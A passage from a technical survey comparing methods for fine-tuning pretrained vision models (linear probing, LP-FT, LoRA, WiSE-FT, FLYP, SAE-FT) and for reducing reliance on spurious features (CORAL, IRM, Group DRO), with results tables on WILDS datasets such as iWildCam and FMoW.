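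The theory is weakest on LP-FT. Kumar and colleagues prove that it avoids distortion, but only for perfect pretrained features, where linear probing already makes no errors. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) proves an advantage for LP-FT under concept shift when several clients share a model and one fine-tunes it on local data. That proof also assumes a good shared featuriser, and it covers only one gradient step after probing.

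### The experiments on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues trained models on six datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones. Four of the test sets are variants of ImageNet. The others include DomainNet and Living-17. In DomainNet, the training images are sketches, and the test images are photographs, paintings and clip art. In Living-17, the test animals belong to the same broad classes as the training animals but to different subclasses.

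For their FMoW task, they trained on images from North America and tested on images from Africa and Europe, which differs from the WILDS split. Their featuriser was pretrained on unlabelled FMoW images.

| Accuracy | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, average of six | 82.9% | 85.1% | 85.7% |
| OOD, average of ten | 66.2% | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| FMoW, ID | 49.1% | 56.5% | 51.8% |
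| FMoW, OOD | 36.6% | 32.0% | 36.8% |
| DomainNet, OOD | 79.7% | 55.5% | 80.7% |
| Living-17, OOD | 82.2% | 77.8% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10.1, OOD | 82.7% | 92.3% | 93.5% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers tried to reproduce the original datasets as closely as possible, so there was hardly any shift. The average gap was seven points, but almost nine-tenths of it came from DomainNet and two ImageNet variants, all tested with CLIP featurisers.

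Full fine-tuning also did better than linear probing when the pretrained features were poor. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues replaced the featuriser with MoCo-v1, an older one whose ImageNet accuracy was ten points lower. OOD accuracy fell to 71% with full fine-tuning and to 66% with linear probing. The drop was much larger for linear probing because it cannot improve the features.

They also measured how far the features moved during training. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. With LP-FT, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009. ID features moved further than OOD features in nine of the ten comparisons across five datasets.

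This supports the theory only in part. The ID and OOD distances differ by about a tenth, whereas in the worked example the unseen direction does not change at all. Real test images evidently share many directions with the training images. The exception among the ten was full fine-tuning on FMoW, the one dataset related to WILDS, where OOD features moved further than ID features. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) likewise found much larger changes for OOD inputs in models of molecules and materials. Fine-tuning can therefore damage OOD features directly, as well as changing them less than ID features.

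### Learning rates and optimisers

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) repeated some of these comparisons in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*. LP-FT gave acceptable results only with very small learning rates ($3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$) and with the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features using statistics of the training data, frozen. Larger updates move the model away from the head and features that made the first stage useful.

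For models trained on CIFAR-10, they found that full fine-tuning scored higher than linear probing on both shifted test sets, by 7.7 and 3.5 points. Kumar and colleagues had found linear probing better on one of those sets, STL, with the same type of featuriser. So which of the two methods does better can depend on the details of training.

On FMoW, full fine-tuning also beat linear probing, by 40.2% to 37.1%, when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point by OOD accuracy instead of ID accuracy. Linear probing still had the higher average over all ten shifts, at 67.1% against 61.3%. The original result on FMoW therefore depends partly on having to choose a model without OOD data.

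The optimiser can matter as much as the learning rate. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, fully fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on five shifts with two optimisers. SGD uses one learning rate for all weights, while AdamW scales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients. For two CLIP transformers, the OOD accuracies were:

| Network and dataset | SGD | AdamW | SGD with the first layer frozen |
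|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP, Camelyon17 | 86.8% | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| Smaller CLIP, FMoW (Africa) | 37.3% | 40.7% | 40.2% |
| Larger CLIP, Camelyon17 | 83.2% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| Larger CLIP, FMoW (Africa) | 41.0% | 48.3% | 49.9% |

With SGD, the larger network had lower OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 than the smaller one, although ID accuracy was above 99% for both. The first layer, which turns patches of the image into vectors, had much larger gradients than the rest of the network, so SGD changed it too much. Freezing this layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, removed the problem.

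Any claim that full fine-tuning harms a modern transformer needs checking with a second optimiser. On DomainNet, switching the larger CLIP model to AdamW raised OOD accuracy from 60.8% to 93.8%, a bigger difference than the original experiments found between full fine-tuning and linear probing. But on Camelyon17, AdamW lowered the accuracy of a transformer pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs from 92.6% to 87.9%. For older ResNets, the choice of optimiser made little difference on average.

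### Training part of the featuriser

Freezing the first layer is one of many compromises between linear probing and full fine-tuning. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a CLIP model on the source data, then adapted it by training one block of layers at a time on a few labelled examples from the target domain. They found that the best block to train depends on the shift.

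| Part adapted to the target | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Everything | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| First (embedding) layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Head only | 90.1% | 36.9% |

A change of stain alters colours, which the first layer can correct. Buildings in another region differ in shape and spacing, so the later layers have more to learn. These results don't contradict the advice to freeze the first layer, because the training data differ. Lee and colleagues had labels from the new hospital, so the first layer could learn its colours. In the standard WILDS task, the first layer is trained only on images from the training hospitals, and changing it mostly makes it fit their colours more closely. Scores obtained with target labels also shouldn't be compared with ordinary WILDS scores.

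Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the size of the change in another way. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + UV$$

If $W$ is 768 × 768 and the rank is 8, then $U$ is 768 × 8 and $V$ is 8 × 768. Together they have 12,288 trainable numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in $W$. After training, the researcher can add $UV$ to $W$, so the finished model runs no slower.

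*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with other methods on CLIP. On DomainNet, LoRA averaged 69.0% OOD, against 61.5% for full fine-tuning. On iWildCam, LoRA had the higher macro F1 at cameras seen in training (49.7 against 46.5), but the two were almost equal at new cameras (35.9 against 36.4). On CivilComments, with a BERT model, LoRA's worst-group accuracy was five points lower, at 58.5%. A low-rank update preserves useful features, but it may be too constrained to learn a task unlike anything in pretraining.

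Results from image forensics are just as mixed. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) reports that, for finding manipulated regions in photographs, LoRA generalised to other datasets better than full fine-tuning, especially when training data were scarce. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) trained detectors of AI-generated images on the output of one generator. On images collected in the wild, a linear probe on frozen DINOv3 features was 91.4% accurate, while LoRA reached 80.3% at rank 4 and 71.8% at rank 8. LoRA can evidently still overfit to a narrow training set, so it needs to be compared with a linear probe as well as with full fine-tuning.

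### Tests on newer featurisers

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also tested LP-FT. The scores below are for a CLIP transformer, with OOD accuracy on DomainNet averaged over four choices of training domain.

| Method | DomainNet, OOD | iWildCam, ID macro F1 | iWildCam, OOD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 70.1% | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Linear probing | 62.4% | 31.6 | 24.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.5% | 46.5 | 36.4 |
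| LP-FT | 60.0% | 47.4 | 31.8 |

The iWildCam result fits the theory's exception for poor features. CLIP's zero-shot score there is very low, and a linear head can't extract enough from the frozen features. The DomainNet result is harder to explain because the features are clearly good, yet the second stage of LP-FT lowered accuracy below that of the linear probe it started from. Too high a learning rate could cause this, but the published scores aren't enough to tell. With a DINO featuriser, however, the second stage raised DomainNet accuracy by 12 points when the training images were photographs and by 6 when they were sketches.

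*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that, in some tests on text, LP-FT had better OOD results than full fine-tuning and higher ID accuracy than LoRA. LP-FT also changed the features less, as Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts. The paper links this to the size of the head's weights, which grow more during probing than during fine-tuning.

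Frozen features have become much stronger. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 91.1% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, using a linear head on its largest model. Kumar and colleagues' linear probe on a much smaller CLIP model scored 70.6%. If a linear head is already this accurate, fine-tuning has less room to improve accuracy and can lose more of it by damaging the features.

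*Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on WILDS. It compares fine-tuning all of a DINOv3 model with training a small head on the same model while the model stays frozen. The head uses attention to combine features from different parts of the image, so it is more flexible than a linear probe, but it has under 1% as many weights as the network. FMoW scores are for the worst region.

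| Method | iWildCam, OOD macro F1 | FMoW | Protein microscopy, F1 | Chest X-rays, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 43.4 | 40.5 | 52.6 | 80.7 |
| Frozen DINOv3 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 75.9 |
| Featuriser adapted without labels, then frozen | 50.0 | 48.4 | 60.0 | 81.1 |
| The same, guided by metadata (FINO) | 52.9 | 53.3 | 61.2 | 81.7 |

Freezing the featuriser gave better results on animals and satellite images and worse results on microscopy and X-rays, which look least like web photographs, as one would expect from the quality of the features. But a recent featuriser does not necessarily produce good features. Frozen features from SigLIP2, an image-text model, scored only 11.3 on iWildCam.

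The last two rows show an option that the original comparison did not include. Gardès and colleagues continued self-supervised training of the featuriser on images from the training domains, then froze it. FINO, their full method, also uses metadata. On FMoW it trains the features to reflect the geographic subregion and to hide the year. Before unfreezing the network, they train its new heads for a while because, as in LP-FT, random heads would disrupt the pretrained weights. Replacing the metadata with the task's own labels gave no improvement on FMoW (48.3 against 48.4 without any guidance).

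### When to freeze

A frozen probe is almost always worth running first. In *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (2026), linear probing needed only about 15% of the GPU memory of full fine-tuning. The trained head can also initialise LP-FT. Probing earlier layers too may help if the task looks unlike the pretraining data. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that intermediate layers became more useful as the data grew less like the pretraining data.

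The probe's ID score is the best first sign of whether to train the featuriser as well. If it is close to full fine-tuning's score on the same data, the features are probably good enough, and freezing them is the safer choice under a large shift. If it is far behind, as with CLIP on iWildCam, the featuriser has to be trained. The comparison should then include OOD validation data, because full fine-tuning's usual ID advantage is weak evidence of how well it will do on new domains.

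Scarce or unreliable labels are another reason to freeze the featuriser. With only 1% of the labels in the protein task, the score from full fine-tuning fell from 53.3 to 29.3, while a probe on FINO's frozen features still scored 50.9. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that LP-FT also often fails when target data are limited.

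Wrong labels can do even more harm. In *Label Noise* (2024), LP-FT on a small DINOv2 model reached 98.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, compared with 96.1% for linear probing. With the noisiest set of human labels, LP-FT fell to 67.4% and linear probing to 91.1%. This matters for iWildCam, where some labels are wrong.

Anyone who unfreezes the featuriser should start from the head already trained on frozen features and search over learning rates that include some about ten times lower than for ordinary fine-tuning. For a transformer, comparing AdamW against SGD with the first layer frozen is also worthwhile. LoRA is worth trying next if memory is limited or full fine-tuning lowers OOD accuracy. With image-text models, averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning, or keeping the contrastive loss from pretraining, can preserve more of the original robustness.

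A head trained on a frozen featuriser can still use a spurious feature that the featuriser encodes, and LP-FT starts fine-tuning from that head. Retraining the head on data where the feature is no longer correlated with the label addresses this more directly.

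## Fine-tuning image-text models without losing robustness

CLIP is an image-text model that can classify images zero-shot, from class names alone, but it does this poorly on WILDS. Most papers in this area use its ViT-B/16 version, a transformer that splits a 224 × 224 image into 16 × 16-pixel patches. Its zero-shot scores are a macro F1 of 11.0 on new iWildCam cameras and an accuracy of 18.7% in the worst FMoW region. Ordinary fine-tuning raises these to about 35 and 40% respectively, so CLIP has to be trained for use on these datasets.

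The worry that fine-tuning reduces robustness comes from results on ImageNet. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the same model on ImageNet, which raised its accuracy there from 68.3% to 81.4% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet from 58.7% to 54.8%. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a newer model, a SigLIP2 of similar size, whose average accuracy on four of those shifted sets fell from 71.8% to 60.5% after fine-tuning.

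On iWildCam and FMoW, the OOD score is already so low before fine-tuning that it can hardly fall, so any damage is harder to see. Fine-tuning may still distort general features that would have helped at a new camera, and the OOD score then rises less than it could have. Researchers have proposed several remedies, most of which keep the fine-tuned model close to the original in some way.

### Averaging weights

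Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced the simplest remedy, WiSE-FT. It starts from the zero-shot model, whose head consists of the text features of each class name. The researcher fine-tunes the image encoder and this head on the labelled data, then averages every weight with its original value:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

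Here $\theta_0$ denotes the zero-shot weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned weights. The result is a single network, so it runs no slower than the fine-tuned one, and trying another $\alpha$ requires no retraining.

If only the head has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Suppose the fine-tuned model scores "deer" 4 points above "boar" on a familiar photograph of a deer, while the zero-shot model scores it 1 point below. On a sketch of a deer, the fine-tuned model scores "deer" 1 point below "boar" and the zero-shot model scores it 3 points above. Each model gets one picture wrong, but their average gets both right, by 1.5 points and 1 point. This works because each model is more confident on the picture it gets right. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet and most of its shifted versions.

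There is no general reason for averaging to work when fine-tuning has changed the whole network. The average of two networks trained from different random starting points usually performs no better than an untrained network. Fine-tuning seems to be an exception because both sets of weights share a starting point, and accuracy stays high all along the line between them. With ViT-B/16 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the averaged model reached 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 81.3% for the fine-tuned model. Its average accuracy on the five shifted sets was 63.0%, against 53.8% for the fine-tuned model and 58.1% for the zero-shot model. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the task.

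WiSE-FT also makes the choice of learning rate matter less. Two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points, so one could not have picked the better rate using ID data.

The method needs a zero-shot head, which purely visual featurisers lack. For those, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages a linear-probed model with one trained by LP-FT.

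A model soup averages several fine-tuned models and leaves out the zero-shot one:

$$\theta_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times with different settings. A uniform soup averages the weights of all the models. A greedy soup starts with the model that has the best validation accuracy and tries adding the others in descending order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the averaged model does no worse on the validation set. The greedy soup scored 81.0% on ImageNet and 50.8% under distribution shift, while the best single model scored 80.4% and 47.8%. Combining the outputs of all 72 models gave almost the same result as the greedy soup but took 72 times as much computation per prediction.

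### Keeping the pretraining loss

Ordinary fine-tuning replaces CLIP's contrastive loss with a classification loss and leaves the text encoder unused. FLYP, the method in *Finetune like you pretrain*, keeps both. It turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a deer" and continues training as if the labelled dataset were more web data. For a batch of $B$ images with features $v_i$ and caption features $t_i$, the loss is

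$$-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term measures how well the model matches an image to its caption, and the second measures how well it matches a caption to its image. Training updates both encoders, and the fine-tuned model classifies the same way a zero-shot model does.

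If a batch contains two photographs of deer, the loss wrongly pushes the first away from the second one's caption, even though the captions are the same. Goyal and colleagues removed the terms that do this on a two-class pathology task, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. They conclude that the benefit comes from matching the pretraining procedure exactly, but they cannot explain why.

On iWildCam, the evidence for FLYP comes mainly from cameras seen in training, where it raised macro F1 from 48.1 with ordinary fine-tuning to 52.2. At new cameras, macro F1 rose only from 35.0 to 35.6, well within the uncertainty of 1.2 points. Adding weight averaging raised FLYP's score at new cameras to 37.1.

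### Using the zero-shot model as a teacher

Other methods add a penalty for departing from the zero-shot model's predictions. CAR-FT applies this penalty to predictions about an image's context, meaning its setting or style. The text encoder turns descriptions of contexts, such as "a painting of", into features, and the image encoder then uses these to give a probability for each context. The penalty is the difference between these probabilities before and after fine-tuning, so it discourages changes in the predicted context but not in the predicted class, such as the species of an animal.

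CaRot adds a term to FLYP's loss that trains the model to match a teacher's predictions. The teacher starts as the zero-shot model, and its weights are then updated slowly as a running average of the weights of the model being fine-tuned.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, aim the penalty at spurious features. A language model lists settings that could mislead a classifier, and these go into the captions, as in "a photo of a deer in the snow". For each image $i$, the model computes probabilities $q_i$ over the altered captions of the other classes in the batch. The zero-shot model computes $\tilde q_i$ in the same way, and the loss becomes

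$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde q_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The aim is to fine-tune the model without making it more responsive to snow.

Most of StarFT's gain over FLYP on the shifted ImageNet sets comes from the penalty itself rather than the misleading words. Average accuracy was 60.6% with FLYP alone, 63.2% with the penalty on plain captions, 63.8% with random words added to the captions, and 64.2% with the spurious settings added. The case for the settings is stronger on Waterbirds, where accuracy in the worst group was 40.2% with StarFT and 21.5% with FLYP. Neither model had trained on that dataset.

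### Searching for a loss

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *AutoFT*, let a search choose the loss. AutoFT combines nine terms:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i L_i$$

The nine loss terms include the ordinary classification loss, FLYP's contrastive loss and two measures of distance from the pretrained weights. For each trial on iWildCam or FMoW, the search picks a weight for each term, a learning rate and a few other settings, fine-tunes for ten steps, and scores the model on 1,000 images from the OOD validation set. After 500 trials, a full training run uses the best settings.

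On new iWildCam cameras, AutoFT with ViT-B/16 scored 38.3 when it searched for a loss using OOD validation images. Searching with ID validation images gave 35.8, barely above ordinary fine-tuning's 35.0, and reusing a loss found on FMoW gave 35.5. The flexible loss therefore contributes little without OOD data from the same task. The WILDS rules allow tuning on the OOD validation set, but the methods that AutoFT beat were tuned on ID data, so part of AutoFT's lead comes from its access to OOD data during tuning.

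### Sparse autoencoders

The method of Morelli and colleagues, SAE-FT, works on the image features alone. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of features as a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. The hope is that each entry stands for one recognisable concept, such as "ladder" or "red paint". For ViT-B/16 the longer list has 2,048 entries, of which only 16 are active for any image:

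$$s = \text{TopK}(W_e r) \qquad\qquad \tilde r = W_d\, s$$

Here $r$ is the original feature vector, $s$ the sparse list and $\tilde r$ the reconstruction. Morelli and colleagues train the autoencoder on the zero-shot model's features for the training images, which takes no labels, and then freeze it. During fine-tuning they compare each image's features before ($r^0$, $s^0$) and after ($r$, $s$), and minimise

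$$L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda_1 \lVert (r - r^0) - W_d (s - s^0)\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p} \sum_{k:\, s^0_k = 0} |s_k|$$

where $p$ is the length of the sparse list. The first penalty grows when the features change in a way that the autoencoder's concepts cannot express. The second grows when a concept that was inactive for the image becomes active. Strengthening or weakening a concept that was already active costs nothing under the second penalty. In their example, the zero-shot model mistakes a fire engine for a pickup truck, and SAE-FT corrects this by strengthening "ladder" and weakening "red paint".

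If the background feature "grass" was active in a photograph of a deer, the model can strengthen it as easily as "antlers". SAE-FT limits how far the features drift, but it cannot distinguish relevant features from spurious ones.

Morelli and colleagues also test a much simpler penalty, $\lambda\lVert r - r^0\rVert^2$, which they call $L_2$. It differs from L2-SP, an older method that penalises changes in the weights. On ImageNet, SAE-FT and $L_2$ perform almost equally, averaging 64.6% and 64.5% under shift. SAE-FT is also sensitive to the number of active concepts in the autoencoder. Increasing it from 16 to 32, with the other settings unchanged, lowered accuracy on one shifted set from 52.6% to 46.3%.

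### Results on iWildCam and FMoW

The iWildCam scores are macro F1. For FMoW, the ID score is average accuracy and the OOD score is worst-region accuracy, so the difference between them does not measure how much the shift lowers accuracy.

| Backbone and input | Method | iWildCam OOD | FMoW OOD | iWildCam ID | FMoW ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 224 px | Zero-shot | 11.0 | 18.7 | 8.7 | 20.4 |
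| | Full fine-tuning | 35.6 | 40.2 | 47.2 | 68.6 |
| | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 30.8 | 40.3 | 38.6 | 61.5 |
| | WiSE-FT, best α | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.8 | 69.2 |
| | FLYP | 36.6 | 40.1 | 48.5 | 68.6 |
| | CaRot | 29.2 | 26.8 | 40.6 | 51.9 |
| | CAR-FT | 37.0 | 40.7 | 45.8 | 68.4 |
| | StarFT | 37.1 | 41.0 | 50.1 | 68.4 |
| | $L_2$ on features | 34.7 | 42.8 | 48.1 | 69.2 |
| | SAE-FT | 38.1 | 42.8 | 49.6 | 69.2 |
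| | AutoFT | 38.3 | 42.3 | 51.0 | 67.1 |
| ViT-L, input size not stated | Full fine-tuning | 41.4 | 46.1 | 55.8 | 66.9 |
| | Model soup | 43.3 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 69.5 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 px | Zero-shot | 15.5 | 23.8 | 15.1 | 28.0 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 39.9 | 46.0 | 52.1 | 73.3 |
| | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 55.8 | 73.0 |
| | FLYP with averaging | 46.0 | | 59.9 | |
| | AutoFT with averaging | 52.0 | 51.8 | 63.5 | 72.1 |

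The ViT-B/16 rows, except AutoFT, come from a comparison that Morelli and colleagues published in 2026. SAE-FT has the best OOD scores among them, but its iWildCam score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across three runs, so its one-point lead over StarFT is uninformative. Its 3.4-point lead over $L_2$ may be real. On FMoW, SAE-FT and $L_2$ have identical scores, so the autoencoder added nothing.

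The comparison also combines runs by different teams. Morelli and colleagues took the scores for full fine-tuning, FLYP, CAR-FT, CaRot and StarFT from Kim and colleagues, whose FLYP model scored 3.7 points lower on familiar iWildCam cameras than the one Goyal and colleagues trained. Kim and colleagues also give two ID scores for full fine-tuning on iWildCam, 45.2 and 47.2. Gaps of a point or two between rows are therefore too small to justify choosing one method over another.

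The larger backbone improves OOD performance more than most of the methods do. Every fine-tuned ViT-L model in the table, including those with ordinary fine-tuning, beats every ViT-B/16 model on OOD data. The backbone also changes the ranking of the methods. On iWildCam, WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 0.5$ scores below full fine-tuning with ViT-B/16, but more than six points above it with ViT-L at 336 pixels.

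### Does it help to stay close to the pretrained weights?

A common explanation for these methods is that they keep the model near its pretrained weights, which hold its general knowledge. The best value of $\alpha$ in WiSE-FT tests this directly, because $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way the model has moved from the zero-shot weights to the fine-tuned ones. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, average accuracy under shift peaks at $\alpha = 0.4$, which fits the explanation well. Morelli and colleagues found a best value of 0.8 on iWildCam and 0.9 on FMoW, so the best models on those datasets are close to the fine-tuned weights.

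Goyal and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They chose $\alpha$ by ID validation score, and for ordinary fine-tuning on iWildCam, the averaged model scored exactly the same as the fine-tuned one. On FMoW, averaging did not help any of their baselines.

The iWildCam value of 0.8 needs some caution. WiSE-FT at $\alpha = 1$ is ordinary fine-tuning, so the best $\alpha$ should do at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on whichever score was used to choose it. Yet WiSE-FT's best iWildCam scores in the table are below those of full fine-tuning on both ID and OOD data. The two rows probably start from different training runs, with a weaker run behind WiSE-FT. The WiSE-FT row therefore can't show whether averaging improved that run, or by how much.

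A weak zero-shot model does not always push the best $\alpha$ towards 1. The strongest evidence for this comes from the original WiSE-FT experiments with ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, where the zero-shot scores were also poor. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the OOD scores were 46.1 on iWildCam and 49.5 on FMoW, and the best $\alpha$ would have added only 0.3 and 0.2 points. The training settings may matter too, since $\alpha$ is a fraction of the distance between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, and a higher learning rate can increase that distance.

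Model soups fit the explanation only loosely. If two fine-tuned models have moved equally far from the pretrained weights in perpendicular directions, the soup that averages them is only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, as far from those weights, even though it doesn't include the zero-shot model. But averaging also cancels some of the random differences between runs, and the soup experiments don't separate the two effects.

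Keeping a model's weights close to the zero-shot model's is also different from keeping its features close. On ImageNet, Morelli and colleagues measured how similar the fine-tuned features were to the zero-shot model's, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.40, WiSE-FT 0.83, SAE-FT 0.99 and $L_2$ 1.00. A model can evidently learn ImageNet, whose pictures resemble web photographs, with almost no change in geometry. They did not report this measurement for iWildCam or FMoW, where the features may have had to change more.

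### When web pretraining covers the data badly

As with BioCLIP, a low zero-shot score does not show that the image features are poor. Goyal and colleagues' linear probe of ViT-B/16 scored 31.1 on new iWildCam cameras and 30.5% in FMoW's worst region, far above the zero-shot scores. (Another team's CLIP probe, described in the previous section, reached only 24.7 on iWildCam.) Much of the zero-shot failure therefore comes from the head built from class names.

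This helps to explain why the teacher-based methods differ so much. CaRot's teacher starts as the zero-shot classifier and passes on that classifier's errors. CaRot scores 6 points below ordinary fine-tuning on iWildCam and 13 below on FMoW. StarFT leaves the correct class out of its penalty for this reason. When Kim and colleagues included the correct class, the OOD score on iWildCam fell from 37.1 to 35.0. CAR-FT and SAE-FT avoid the problem because they do not copy the zero-shot model's class predictions.

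On data that the web covers badly, it may therefore be worth preserving the pretrained features but not the zero-shot head. WiSE-FT cannot do this, because it averages the head along with the features. Starting the average from a linear-probed model, as the low-shot benchmark does for featurisers without a text encoder, would replace the weak head with a trained one. The iWildCam and FMoW results above do not include this experiment for CLIP.

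Anyone who does use WiSE-FT on such data should try the whole range of $\alpha$ on OOD validation images, including 1, instead of accepting the default of 0.5. The $L_2$ penalty on features is a sensible next step because it needs no captions, language model or autoencoder. SAE-FT is worth the added complexity only if it beats this penalty.

Changing the featuriser may improve results more than any of these methods. On new iWildCam cameras, the frozen DINOv3 model in the previous section came within a point of the table's best CLIP result, which used a large backbone, a 500-trial search and weight averaging. FINO, the version adapted with metadata, beat the best CLIP results on both iWildCam and FMoW.

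## Reducing reliance on spurious features

Most of the fine-tuning methods in the previous section preserve pretrained features whether or not they are spurious. The methods in this section use extra information, usually the domain or group of each training example, to make a model rely less on spurious features. The WILDS team tested three such methods, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, which clearly beat ordinary training (ERM) only on CivilComments. Simpler methods, such as balancing the training data or refitting the head, have since matched or nearly matched Group DRO on most benchmarks.

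### What the three algorithms minimise

CORAL, as described earlier, penalises the squared differences between the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $C$ of two batches of features. Here the batches come from two training domains, $a$ and $b$. For a feature vector $z$ in a batch of $n$ examples from domain $a$, the gradient of the covariance term (before multiplying by the penalty weight $\lambda$) is

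$$\frac{4}{n-1}\,(C_a-C_b)(z-\mu_a)$$

A step against this gradient moves $z$ towards its domain's mean in directions where $a$ varies more than $b$, and away from the mean in directions where $a$ varies less.

In *Deep CORAL*, Sun and Saenko (2016) used only the covariance term, and matched labelled data to unlabelled data from the test domain. On photographs of 31 kinds of object, this raised average accuracy over six shifts from 70.1% to 72.1%. The network could minimise the penalty alone by mapping every image to the same point, so the penalty has to be combined with the classification loss. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) adds that CORAL captures only second-order statistics. A feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal feature, so CORAL cannot distinguish them.

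IRM looks for features on which the same head is best in every domain. Checking this exactly would mean fitting a separate head for each domain at every step. In the practical version, Arjovsky and colleagues let $\Phi$ be the whole network, multiply its output by a number $w$ fixed at 1, and penalise any domain whose loss would fall if $w$ changed:

$$\sum_d \left[R_d(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_d(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

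The two meadow cameras from the invented example in the first section show how the penalties differ. The first camera photographs 90% deer and 10% boar, and the second 20% deer and 80% boar. Suppose the correct output is +1 for deer and −1 for boar, with squared loss. One model goes by the background and outputs 0.8 for every meadow photograph, which is the best constant for the first camera. The other always recognises the animal. With the output as the only feature and $\lambda = 1$, the penalties are:

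| Output | CORAL penalty | IRM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Background: 0.8 for every meadow photograph | 0 | 5.0 |
| Animal: +1 for deer, −1 for boar | 2.0 | 0 |

CORAL penalises the correct feature because the two cameras photograph different mixes of animals. Arjovsky and colleagues object to matching feature distributions in general for the same reason. IRM penalises the background feature because a smaller $w$ would reduce the second camera's loss.

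Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an algorithm that keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and alternates between two updates. For a batch that contains every group, with group losses $\ell_g$, they are

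$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta_q \ell_h}} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla_\theta \ell_g$$

If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, the second group's weight grows from 50% to 73% in 100 steps with a step size $\eta_q$ of 0.01, the default in WILDS. If its loss then falls below the first group's, the weights start to move back.

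### The WILDS results

The WILDS team trained all three algorithms with the same networks as ERM. Scores are for the OOD test sets, in the official metrics.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | | | 47.9 |
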